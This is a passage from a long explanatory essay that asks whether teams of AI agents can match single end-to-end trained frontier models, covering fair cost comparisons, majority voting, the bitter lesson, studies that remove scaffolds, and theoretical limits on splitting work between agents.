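# Can modular multi-agent systems compete with end-to-end trained frontier models?

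## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages. The usual alternative is one large language model that does the whole task itself, and the most capable current models are called frontier models. Companies sell both kinds of system. Whether the group can match the single model in quality and price matters to anyone who pays for the work. It also matters to people who think about AI safety, because the answer affects what form very general AI is likely to take.

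Most alignment methods assume one powerful system that one institution builds and tests. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform, will first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. The agents have complementary skills and route each task to whichever agent does it best. Eric Drexler's 2019 model of AI as a set of bounded services is a precursor to the idea, and much of the case for it is economic.

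Multi-agent systems appeal on safety grounds partly because work passing between separate agents leaves transactions that an overseer can log and regulate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose markets for agents with audit trails, reputations and human oversight. But they also warn that accountability is hard to trace when many agents each contribute a little, and that a patchwork AGI could emerge without anyone recognising it at first. How much this matters depends on whether teams of agents can compete with the best single models.

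### One report, produced two ways

Suppose a client wants a financial analysis of a company, with recent news, the key figures from its filings, a trend over several years and a summary.

An end-to-end trained model is a single neural network whose abilities all come from training it as a whole, with no parts designed separately for tasks such as reading tables or doing arithmetic. On its own, it takes in text, outputs text and stops. To have it produce the report, an engineer adds a scaffold, also called a harness. This is the code and prompts that send the model's requests to a search engine or code interpreter, add the results to its context (the text it receives at each step) and determine when to stop. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines "scaffold" and "harness" slightly differently,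 but notes that usage varies and that the difference matters mostly in training.

In a single-agent system, one agent finds the filings, reads them, copies out revenue and net income, writes a short program to compute the trend and drafts the summary. All of this accumulates in one running context.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the team version. An orchestrator, the program or model that assigns the work, sends one agent to search for news and filings. A second agent, good at parsing documents, extracts the figures. A third runs code on those figures, and the orchestrator assembles the results. Tomašev and colleagues present this as a case in which the group has a capability that no member has, which is true because each agent in the example has only its own tool. A frontier model with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter in its scaffold can do all of these jobs, so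 the example doesn't establish whether dividing the work among agents has an advantage over using one model.

Dividing a task among a team of agents gives each one a shorter context, but information can be lost when one agent hands over to another. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling a ledger. The instructions take 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and every transaction adds 400 more. By the hundredth transaction, a lone agent has 41,000 tokens in its context. An agent that takes over at that point with a 300-token summary has only 1,700. The fresh agent has an advantage if models get less reliable as their context fills, but it doesn't have anything the summary left out.

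Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, and 38.3% with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. The higher score also took only about a sixth of the output tokens. If a carefully engineered team of agents beats a model in a crude harness, the engineering alone may therefore explain the win.

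Training can also teach a single agent much of what a hand-built team would do. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, describes rewarding one agent for correct final answers over whole research sessions, so that it learns planning, searching and tool use together. Moonshot argues that hand-built workflows are tied to particular model versions and need constant manual updating. Multi-agent systems are attractive because they are modular, meaning that they have separate parts that can be replaced. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), multi-agent designs allow parallel work and let developers specialise and improve each part separately.

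### Who talks to whom

Five layouts cover most published teams.

- Independent agents with a vote: several agents attempt the same task without seeing each other's work, and a fixed rule such as a majority picks the answer.
- Central orchestrator: one agent hands out subtasks, collects the results and writes the final answer, as in the financial report.
- Peer debate: agents answer separately, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds, until they agree or a judge chooses.
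- Sequential pipeline: a planner cuts the task into ordered steps, and each agent passes its written result to the next.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the work, but the workers can also message each other.

The labels are not quite standard. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also tests an "independent" layout, but its aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so results for that layout are not evidence about voting.

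An orchestrator may follow delegation rules written by a human designer, or it may learn them from training on task outcomes, which is called learned orchestration. The models it can call are its worker pool.

### Three kinds of team

For the contest with frontier models, the membership of a team matters at least as much as its layout.

Some teams consist of weak or narrow specialists. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) compares teams of GPT-5.4 mini and nano, the small models in that family, with the full GPT-5.4 on puzzles. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of the patchwork hypothesis, in which no member of the team is general.

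Other teams combine frontier models from competing companies. *Sakana Fugu* presents a Sakana AI product that coordinates such models and is sold as if it were a single model.

A team may also consist of copies of one frontier model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that can create and direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. In a similar research system from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 directed several instances of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so all the members came from one lab.

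These teams win for different reasons, so a result about one does not carry over to another. When small models beat a large one, the likely causes are their low price or a good breakdown of the task, and the result suggests that the task did not need a frontier model. When rival frontier models win together, it may be because they make different mistakes, and small models would not necessarily do as well. Copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their advantage has to come from fresh contexts, the different information each copy gathers, parallel work or the amount of computation used.

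A team of copies may not do anything a single agent couldn't. Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* that if every agent runs on the same model, one agent can play the roles in turn within a single conversation. It can then reuse the computation already spent on the shared text, which separate agents would have to repeat, though it takes longer when the team could have worked in parallel. A single agent can't replace a mixed team in this way, because one model can neither stand in for another with different weights nor reuse its stored computation.

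Both kinds of frontier team also depend on end-to-end training, the approach they compete with. Every worker in the pool is an end-to-end trained network, and when a lab trains a better one, the team that calls it can improve as well. Even the skill of delegating may come from training, since OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 end to end with coordination of subagents as one of its aims. If such a team beats a lone frontier model, that is a good reason to use the team, but a poor reason to think that another approach can match end-to-end training.

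### What to hold fixed

Teams of agents tend to use more resources than single agents, and using more tends to improve results. Anthropic says of its own research system that such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. A fair test therefore has to give both sides the same amount of some resource, and the difficulty is choosing which one.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a comparison could hold equal: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. Experimenters cannot equalise all six at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks them to declare, before they see any results, which ones they will match. They must also choose whether to use the same model in every system. Doing so isolates the effect of how the systems are organised, but a buyer comparing products has no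 reason to require it.

Each choice of what to hold fixed slightly favors one side. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matches thinking tokens, defined there as tokens spent on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. This leaves out the many tokens that agents in a debate spend reading each other's messages. Kim and colleagues keep tools and prompts identical and match the total number of iterations, so each team member gets fewer rounds than a lone agent. But one iteration can be much longer than another. Token counts also don't measure elapsed time, and Moonshot AI reports that its swarm finishes up to 4.5 times sooner than a single agent.

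Anchan and Sen blame this sort of bookkeeping for much of the disagreement in the field. One side often holds constant the quantity that the other varies.

The same thing happens when single models are compared. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) scores models on finance, coding, legal and tax work. Among the ten most accurate models on November 25, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 70.06%, at $17.94 per test. GPT-6.2 Sol was the cheapest, at $3.18 per test, with 65.07% accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra used the fewest tokens, and Gemini 4 Neon finished fastest.

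### The cheap baseline

There is a way to spend more on one model that needs no team design at all. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it: ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling so that the reasoning differs, and take the most common final answer. If the answers are $y_1, \dots, y_N$, self-consistency returns

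$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y],$$

which is just a majority vote written out (strictly a plurality, since the winner need not have half the votes).

Voting can help even when the model is usually wrong. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, any one attempt will probably fail, but with enough attempts the right answer gets the most votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised an older Google model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. But when the model's most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win.

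Any team should have to beat this, because a team gets extra attempts as a side effect of having members. Take five copies of a model that debate for three rounds. Their opening answers are already five independent samples, and an experimenter could take a vote right there and stop. The later rounds have to earn their keep against that vote, and really against a much larger one. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many single samples the same tokens would buy:

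$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r,$$

where $r$ is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With $K=5$, $T=3$ and $r=0.5$, the debate costs as much as 35 samples. Comparing it with a single attempt, as many early studies did, says very little about the value of debating.

He adds a rule for reading unequal comparisons. We can credit a team with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource as the team. We can rule a gain out if a baseline performed at least as well as the team while using no more of that resource.

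Voting requires answers that can match, such as a growth rate, so it doesn't work for financial reports, which will never match word for word. For open-ended work, the closest equivalent is to generate several drafts independently and have one more model call read them all and choose or merge them, though this is, strictly speaking, already a very small multi-agent system.

### How the winner changes

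The figures below are invented. Four systems each produce 100 financial reports, and a grader checks one computed number in each. All four have the same tools, because if only the multi-agent team could use a database of filings, the results would reflect access to the database. The frontier model costs $10 per million tokens and the small model costs $1. Repeated runs happen in parallel.

| System | Tokens per report | Cost | Time | Correct out of 100 |
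|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent, one run | 200,000 | $2 | 20 min | 70 |
| Frontier agent, vote over five runs | 1,000,000 | $10 | 20 min | 80 |
| Team of small models | 1,000,000 | $1 | 10 min | 74 |
| Small model alone, vote over five runs | 1,000,000 | $1 | 10 min | 76 |

The team scores 74 and a single run of the frontier agent scores 70, so the team's developer would announce a win. That comparison is unfair on tokens, because the frontier agent was allowed only a fifth as many as the team. With the same million tokens, it scores 80. The developer's claim does hold on money, since the single frontier run costs twice as much as the team, and reaching 80 costs ten times as much. If the deadline is fifteen minutes, the frontier agent delivers nothing.

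The last row shows that the small model, working alone and voting over its own answers, beats the team for the same tokens, money and time. The saving the developer described was real, but it came from the small model's price, and the customer could have had it without the team.

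## The bitter lesson: the historical case against built-in modularity

A team of agents that beats a single model at today's prices may still lose to next year's model. The best-known reason to expect this comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge.

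He attributes this mostly to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of computation, and on that assumption, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the rest.

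Sutton gives four cases. In chess, the system that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once looked for edges and other hand-defined features, but later switched to neural networks that learn their own.

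Sutton names two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. He writes that building in knowledge always helps in the short term but later plateaus and can even hold back progress, and that the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He doesn't say that all structure disappears. Modern vision networks still use convolution, a very general human idea that applies the same small filter across a whole image.

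In the essay, Sutton includes "multiple agents" in a list of things that researchers should stop trying to find simple ways to think about. He means the other agents that an AI has to understand in the world around it, so he is not judging systems made of several agents.

### From chess programs to teams of agents

To turn Sutton's history into an argument against multi-agent systems, we need three premises.

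1. Hand-designed roles, routes and handoffs encode a designer's ideas about how to solve the problem.
2. Such ideas improve results at first.
3. With more computation and training, models that lack the design overtake it, and the design begins to hold newer models back.

Most teams with named roles fit premise 1, and so do many single agents. The One Useful Thing newsletter post *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* describes the system prompts of Manus, a general-purpose agent, which contain hundreds of lines of custom text, including detailed instructions for writing a to-do list. According to *Beyond Rule-Based Workflows* (2026), the designer of a multi-agent workflow has to specify the states a task can be in, the routing between agents, and the rules for what text each agent receives. No designer can foresee every edge case. In the paper's alternative, an orchestrator works out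 the routing by exchanging messages with the other agents, and four coordination patterns emerged that no one had written into a workflow.

But a multi-agent system doesn't have to contain many ideas about the problem. Having five copies of a model answer separately and vote, or giving each subtask a fresh context, builds in almost no knowledge of finance or chess. These are mainly ways of using computation. Premise 1 therefore applies much more to what a designer writes into the roles than to the use of several agents.

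Martin (2025) went through the whole cycle in about a year with his open-source research agent. In late 2024 he released a version in which an orchestrator divided each request into report sections, and workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel. He didn't let the models call tools, because they did so unreliably at the time. Tool calling improved within months, but his workflow couldn't use it. The reports were also sometimes disjointed. He rebuilt the system to plan more flexibly, but each sub-agent still wrote its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed. He then moved all the writing into a single final step. That version scored 43.5 on a benchmark for research agents, placing it in the top ten.

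This is one developer's account, without a controlled comparison, but it fits premises 2 and 3 well. The final version still uses several agents to gather material, so the account doesn't show a single agent replacing a team. Martin's rule, which he takes from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, is to add the structure that current models need and remove it before it becomes a bottleneck.

### How training absorbs a scaffold

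Reasoning is the best example of the mechanism behind premise 3. Early chat models answered at once, so developers approximated deliberation with programs that called a model many times, for example to propose several approaches, criticise each one and continue with the best. In Latent Space's 2025 interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls how much engineering went into building such systems on GPT-4o. OpenAI then trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models did the task when given only the question, and Brown says the old scaffolding in many ways made results worse.

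In training, the model attempts a problem, writing intermediate reasoning of any length, and gets a reward if the final answer is right. Attempts in which it checks a step or abandons a bad approach succeed more often, so training makes those behaviors more common without a programmer deciding when the model should check its work. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, show accuracy and response length rising together as DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way.

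A smaller example is the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to prompts to get better answers until training made it unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that training will also make hand-written agent roles unnecessary. Its example is Anthropic's research system, whose prompts defined a "citations subagent" and a "search subagent" and fixed how many agents to start.

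Developers can also use a scaffold deliberately as a training aid and then take it away. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a second model watches a training run, identifies where the student model gets stuck and adds guidance to its training prompts. This matters because a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. When each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

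$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts per group and a 2% success rate, only 15% of groups contain the mix of successes and failures that makes them useful for training. Guidance that raises the success rate to 40% increases that share to 98%, but guidance so strong that 99% of attempts succeed reduces it to 8%. The teacher in *AutoScaffold* therefore adjusts its help as the student improves. The students were tested without any scaffold on physical-world tasks, search-based questions, mathematics and code for graphics chips, and they beat models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The scaffold here is text in a prompt, so the result doesn't establish that training can absorb a team's division of labour in the same way.

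Models have also not fully absorbed hand-built methods, as programming contests show. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI combined extra training with answer-selection strategies engineered for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model allowed 10,000 submissions per problem passed the gold-medal threshold without such strategies, but few users would pay for that much computation. An outer loop still helps when submissions are more limited. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), training raised a small model's single-submission score on the 2025 problems. The model reached gold with 50 submissions and a program that had it repeatedly refine its solutions.

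Meanwhile, developers build new scaffolds for longer tasks. According to the Stanford CS224R slides, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and a later mathematics model for hours, and "scaffolds operate over days/weeks". Brown expects models to replace those scaffolds too. Developers may also keep building new scaffolds for tasks just beyond what the current model can do alone. There would then always be a market for scaffolds, but no particular design would last long.

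### Removing the scaffold from strong models

Studies from 2026 that vary the scaffold while keeping the model fixed disagree about how far absorption has gone.

The best support for it comes from machine-learning engineering, where an agent must build the most accurate predictor it can from a dataset. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) rebuilt the usual components of published harnesses in one codebase and tested them one at a time. Most of their tests used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on MLE-bench, a set of past data-science competitions where agents win medals by matching strong human entries. Each system had the same hardware and time limit.

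The largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself, instead of only writing a script through a chat interface. Little else helped after that. Four strategies for searching through candidate solutions performed about equally, and a single agent session that ran for 24 hours with no imposed strategy had the highest medal rate.

Adding agents to that session didn't help either. On 14 competitions, the lone agent won medals in 55.7% of runs. When the researchers encouraged it to delegate to subagents, it won medals in 45.2%. Three independent copies reached 52.4%, and three copies that could broadcast messages to one another reached 33.3%. Much of the drop to 33.3% came from choosing the wrong submission. With each run's best submission by hidden test score, the broadcasting copies would have won medals in 53.0% of runs and the lone agent in 60.4%. The copies also had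 to share one graphics processor, which makes the comparison fair for a buyer with a fixed machine but removes much of the benefit of working in parallel.

Brilliantov and colleagues then ran four published harnesses against the plain session. With GLM 5.2, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of competitions and the best harness in 47.1%. No harness was significantly better than the plain session with any frontier model. One harness did better on average only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Tokens for the plain session cost more, $12.12 per run against $1.95 for one harness, because it kept resending its growing context. The day of hardware cost between $24 and $85, so hardware was still the larger expense.

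They conclude that training models as coding agents substitutes for hand-built scaffolding, and cite Sutton. Records of the runs fit this, since the lone agent explored unusual techniques and later shifted towards refining what worked, much as the harnesses would have made it do. The experiment doesn't isolate training as the cause, but one comparison nearly does. The finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from direct access to files and code than their preview versions did. Labs also train models heavily for coding, so training should start to replace scaffolding early there.

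Specialised scaffolding still outperformed a general agent on games with unfamiliar rules. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent with one specialised for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Both agents used the same models and had the same information about the games. The specialised agent's scaffold sorted its observations by level and attempt, required it to keep a written account of how the game works, and used a script to handle restarts. The benchmark's score rewards finishing levels in few actions.

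| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Lead | Token cost of specialised agent, relative to general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57% | 53.19% | 25.62 | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45% | 71.11% | 20.66 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.81% | 92.24% | 21.43 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.59% | 97.85% | 8.26 | 1.7 times |

(These are the 25 public games and a different harness from the ones OpenAI tested, so the scores are not comparable with the 13.3% and 38.3% mentioned earlier.)

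The specialised agent's lead shrinks by two-thirds from the top row to the bottom, as we would expect from absorption. But an agent that already scores 90% can't gain 25 points. Measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gain from the specialised scaffold rises from 35% in the top row to 79% in the bottom one. So we can't tell from the table whether scaffolding is losing its value. The specialised agent also spent more tokens in every row, so Rodionov can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra computation.

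In one test, he started from a slightly improved version of the general agent and let a script decide when to restart a game. This change alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the agent's remaining deficit. The agent's instructions already included the rule for restarting, but the model didn't apply it reliably. A scaffold can therefore help even when it contains no knowledge that the model lacks. However, all of these agents worked alone, so the results don't favour teams in particular.

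If models absorb scaffolds, stronger models should depend on them less. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction in advance and then tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model ran in three scaffolds:

- a plain loop of reasoning and acting
- a team in which the same model served as planner, actor and rater
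- a two-stage design that wrote a plan and then carried it out

Among Anthropic's models, the prediction held on the easier questions. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the small Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus, the strongest of the three, went from 56% in the plain loop to 84% with the team. These figures exclude attempts spoiled by an interface fault, and counting those as failures reduces the gap for Opus on the harder questions to 14 points. Google's and OpenAI's models gained only 5.8 and 1.6 points from the team, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

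This is evidence against a smooth decline in the value of scaffolding, but it has two problems. Starace switched off reasoning mode in every model to control costs. Reasoning is the ability that replaced the earlier scaffolds, so the planner and rater may just have restored part of what was lost. The plain loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, so the 28 points combine the effects of structure and tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the harder questions with the simpler two-stage design (86.0% at $0.23 per correct answer) than with the team (75.2% at $0.41).

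The dependence on scaffolding is much clearer in small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a harness for models that run on a laptop. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 out of 1 with it, and 0.271 with the best of three existing harnesses. In those three harnesses, the model stopped within two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although the budget allowed at least ninety. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and work, and does not let the model declare the task finished until they do. Wang and Huang say that a large model provides this control itself, but they leave open how the effect scales with size.

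This is awkward for the patchwork hypothesis. Teams of weak specialists depend the most on designed structure, so they could lose the most when a larger model can work without it.

### Does the lesson favour learned teams?

The main reply to this argument is that Sutton objects to structure that people build in by hand. He recommends building in only the methods by which a system can discover structure for itself, so a division of labour that emerges from search or training would be consistent with his advice.

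Several researchers who accept the lesson draw this conclusion. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues against fixed workflows because each new generation of models makes their assumptions obsolete, but adds that this is "not an argument against multi-agent systems". It proposes moving coordination into shared infrastructure that finds suitable agents, verifies their work and reroutes a task when one fails. In its small experiments, verifying and rerouting worked when agents failed systematically, while retrying or switching to a fixed backup did not. Brown also works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI. He criticizes earlier work in the field for relying too much on hand-made rules, and thinks that very large numbers of AIs, cooperating and competing over a long time, could achieve far more than any AI can today.

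Some evidence already suggests that automated design can beat human design. In *ReCreate* (2026), by Hao, Wang and colleagues, one agent reads the records of another agent's successes and failures and uses them to rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow. Agents developed this way from a minimal scaffold outperformed human-designed agents across thirteen test settings. The result is still a scaffold, but its contents come from trial and error, which is much closer to what Sutton recommends.

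The bitter lesson favors methods that can use more computation, and a team of agents may also be one. A chain of thought is serial, so a model that thinks longer makes its user wait longer, whereas agents can work in parallel. But the gains from plain voting flatten out before 100 samples, according to the Stanford CS224R slides. A team that still improved when it added its thousandth agent would be a scaling method in Sutton's sense. Epoch AI expects labs to build such teams by training models to decide how many subagents to start and how to divide the work.

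The counter-reply is that a team trained this way is hardly an alternative to end-to-end training. If a lab rewards copies of one model for their joint result, a single set of weights learns every role, and the division into agents exists only at run time. An overseer could still log the messages between the copies, but a customer who replaced one copy with a competitor's model would lose whatever the copies had learned about working together, so the system would no longer be modular in the useful sense. In the limit, a capable enough model could carry out the whole exchange internally, and a fixed division into agents would only constrain it. That limit may be far away because models have finite contexts and users have deadlines, and the formal results on splitting work bear on when it applies.

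This counter-reply assumes that someone can train the whole team. A lab can do that with copies of its own model, but a company that combines rival frontier models can train only the orchestrator, because it doesn't have the other models' weights. Brown expects the routers that choose between one company's models to disappear as the company merges those models into one, but he allows that there may be reasons to route between providers. Learned modular systems are therefore most likely to stay modular where competing companies own the models.

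## What theory says about splitting work between agents

A short proof shows that splitting work between agents gains nothing if the model is ideal, because a single ideal model could carry out the team's whole exchange internally. Real models fall short of this ideal in ways that theory can also describe, and any advantage a team has must come from those shortfalls.

### What a message leaves out

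Tran and Kiela base their argument on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $C$ everything in a single agent's context, and $M$ the messages the agents in a team pass on. The agent that writes the team's final answer sees $M$ instead of $C$.

Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. If $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$, then the information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

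$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

The crucial assumption is that $M=g(C)$. The agents write their messages from the context and nothing else, although chance may affect the wording. Anyone who already has $C$ then learns nothing more about $Y$ from $M$, so $I(Y;M\mid C)=0$. We can add up the information in $C$ and $M$ together in either order, which gives

$$I(Y;C)+I(Y;M\mid C)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;C\mid M).$$

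The second term is zero and the last can't be negative, so $I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$.

A similar argument shows that a single agent with the full context, using its best possible rule for answering, is right at least as often as the team. It could write the team's messages to itself, apply the team's rule for turning them into an answer, and be right exactly as often.

For example, suppose a client asks whether a company's debt rose last year, and yes and no are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty. The filings contain the answer, so a single agent that reads them perfectly gets the whole bit and is never wrong. In a team, one agent summarises the filings for another, and the summary omits the debt figure 20% of the time. The summaries therefore provide 0.8 bits on average. When the figure is missing, the second agent guesses and is wrong half the time, so the team is wrong 10% of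 the time overall.

Now suppose the filings run to hundreds of pages and the single agent overlooks the figure 30% of the time. It then gets only 0.7 bits and is wrong 15% of the time. If the team's readers each have a short section, and their summaries still omit the figure only 20% of the time, the team is wrong less often.

Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing $C$ with a degraded version that stands for what the model actually uses. The inequality still implies that a team can't outperform a single agent that uses $C$ perfectly, but it no longer rules out a team outperforming a real one. They predict that the single agent's lead will shrink as its use of the context gets worse, and that a well-designed team may sometimes overtake it.

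The assumption $M=g(C)$ also fails when agents gather information. If a subagent opens a document that the lead agent never reads, its message can contain facts that are not in $C$. A lone agent with the same search tool could open the document too, but it would need more time and a longer context, so this exception matters mostly when time or context is limited. The difference is one of ability only if some agents have exclusive access to information, for example because a company lets only its own agents read its records.

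The inequality also ignores how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a message containing the factors adds no information to a context that already contains the number, but it saves the recipient the work of finding them. Much of what agents send each other consists of conclusions that the recipient could in principle have reached from the same material. Under the proof's measure, these messages have no value.

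In practice, a lone agent can write the team's messages itself if its teammates are copies of it, and probably also if they are weak specialists. It can't if one of them is a rival frontier model that knows things the agent doesn't. The proof avoids this limit by letting the lone agent use any conceivable rule, including one that already contains the rival's knowledge. The argument is therefore strongest against teams of copies and weakest against teams of rival frontier models.

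### Easy steps that are hard to combine

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) formalize the point about computation. They prove that a model may be able to perform every step of a procedure and still be unable to represent the whole procedure. Training may therefore be unable to move the work of a harness into a model's weights, which the bitter-lesson argument expects it to do.

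The theorem uses a path-finding problem, such as determining whether any route leads from a start to a target on a map with 1,000 places and one-way roads. The model only has to determine whether a road runs directly from one given place to another, which it can look up in a table. The harness is an ordinary search program. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, queries the model to find the roads leaving each one, adds the new places and continues until it finds the target or runs out of places. This takes at most $1{,}000^2$ (one million) lookups, and the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the number of places.

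A student model without the harness has to decide from the whole map at once. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes each token through the same number of layers however large the map is. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything such a network can. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and at most polynomially many gates in the size of the input, and their gates can take a majority of their inputs.

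Path-finding in a directed graph is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If TC⁰ circuits could solve path-finding on every directed graph, they could solve every problem in NL. The theorem assumes that they can't, as most complexity theorists believe.

Letting the student write down some reasoning first doesn't help if the reasoning is short. The theorem allows a chain of thought whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input size. The table of roads has a million entries, so that logarithm is about 20. If each symbol can take two values, there are only $2^{20}$ possible chains of 20 symbols, again about a million. A circuit could check all of them in parallel with two extra layers, so the student would still be in TC⁰.

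Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and Gai and colleagues note that longer chains can make a model more powerful. The result is also asymptotic and worst-case. It rules out a student that is right on every map as maps grow, but does not give the size at which a particular model starts to fail. The winning harness contains only one model, and a single agent that wrote and ran a search program would also solve the problem. The theorem therefore supports loops with external memory, which single-agent systems also have, but not teams in particular.

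Gai and colleagues tested how far a student can internalise a harness. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box through a grid. They put each model in a harness that searched or backtracked, recorded the runs, and trained a student of the same size on the records. Students trained from scratch did worse than the original model did without a harness. Students that started from the original model stayed close to that model's level without a harness, well below its level with one. Changing the number of records, the length of training or the mix of data didn't close the gap.

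Three changes did narrow or close it:

- **A larger student.** Across sizes from 0.1 to 11.5 million parameters, sufficiently large students matched the harness and eventually beat it.
- **A simpler harness.** When the harness only deleted a fixed number of tokens after an error and tried again, a same-size student matched it on familiar problems, though not fully on unfamiliar ones.
- **Longer reasoning.** On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than with the harness. Its accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, and from 19 on it matched the harness.

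A test on competition mathematics used a setup closer to a real team. Copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, attempted each problem separately. Other copies then wrote new solutions from those attempts, in a tree that ended in a single answer. With 85 model calls, the tree scored 43.6%, while a student model of the same size, trained to write out the whole process in one go, levelled off near 36%. Moving to the 4-billion-parameter version of the model closed the gap.

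That last step limits the theorem's commercial value for multi-agent systems. A harness can give a model abilities that the model can't learn from its records, but a model a little over twice as large could learn them. The small model also had its reasoning mode switched off, so it couldn't catch up the other way, through long chains of thought. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs, showed no measurable gain from any tree of up to seven calls and a clear gain only from a tree of 40.

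### How much time a team can save

Deadlines were one of the gaps in the ideal model's guarantee, and here there is an old formula. Suppose one agent needs time $T$ for a task. A fraction $p$ of the work can be shared out, and the rest has to happen in order. With $n$ agents, the shared part takes $pT/n$ and the rest still takes $(1-p)T$, so the speedup is

$$S=\frac{T}{(1-p)T+pT/n}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/n}.$$

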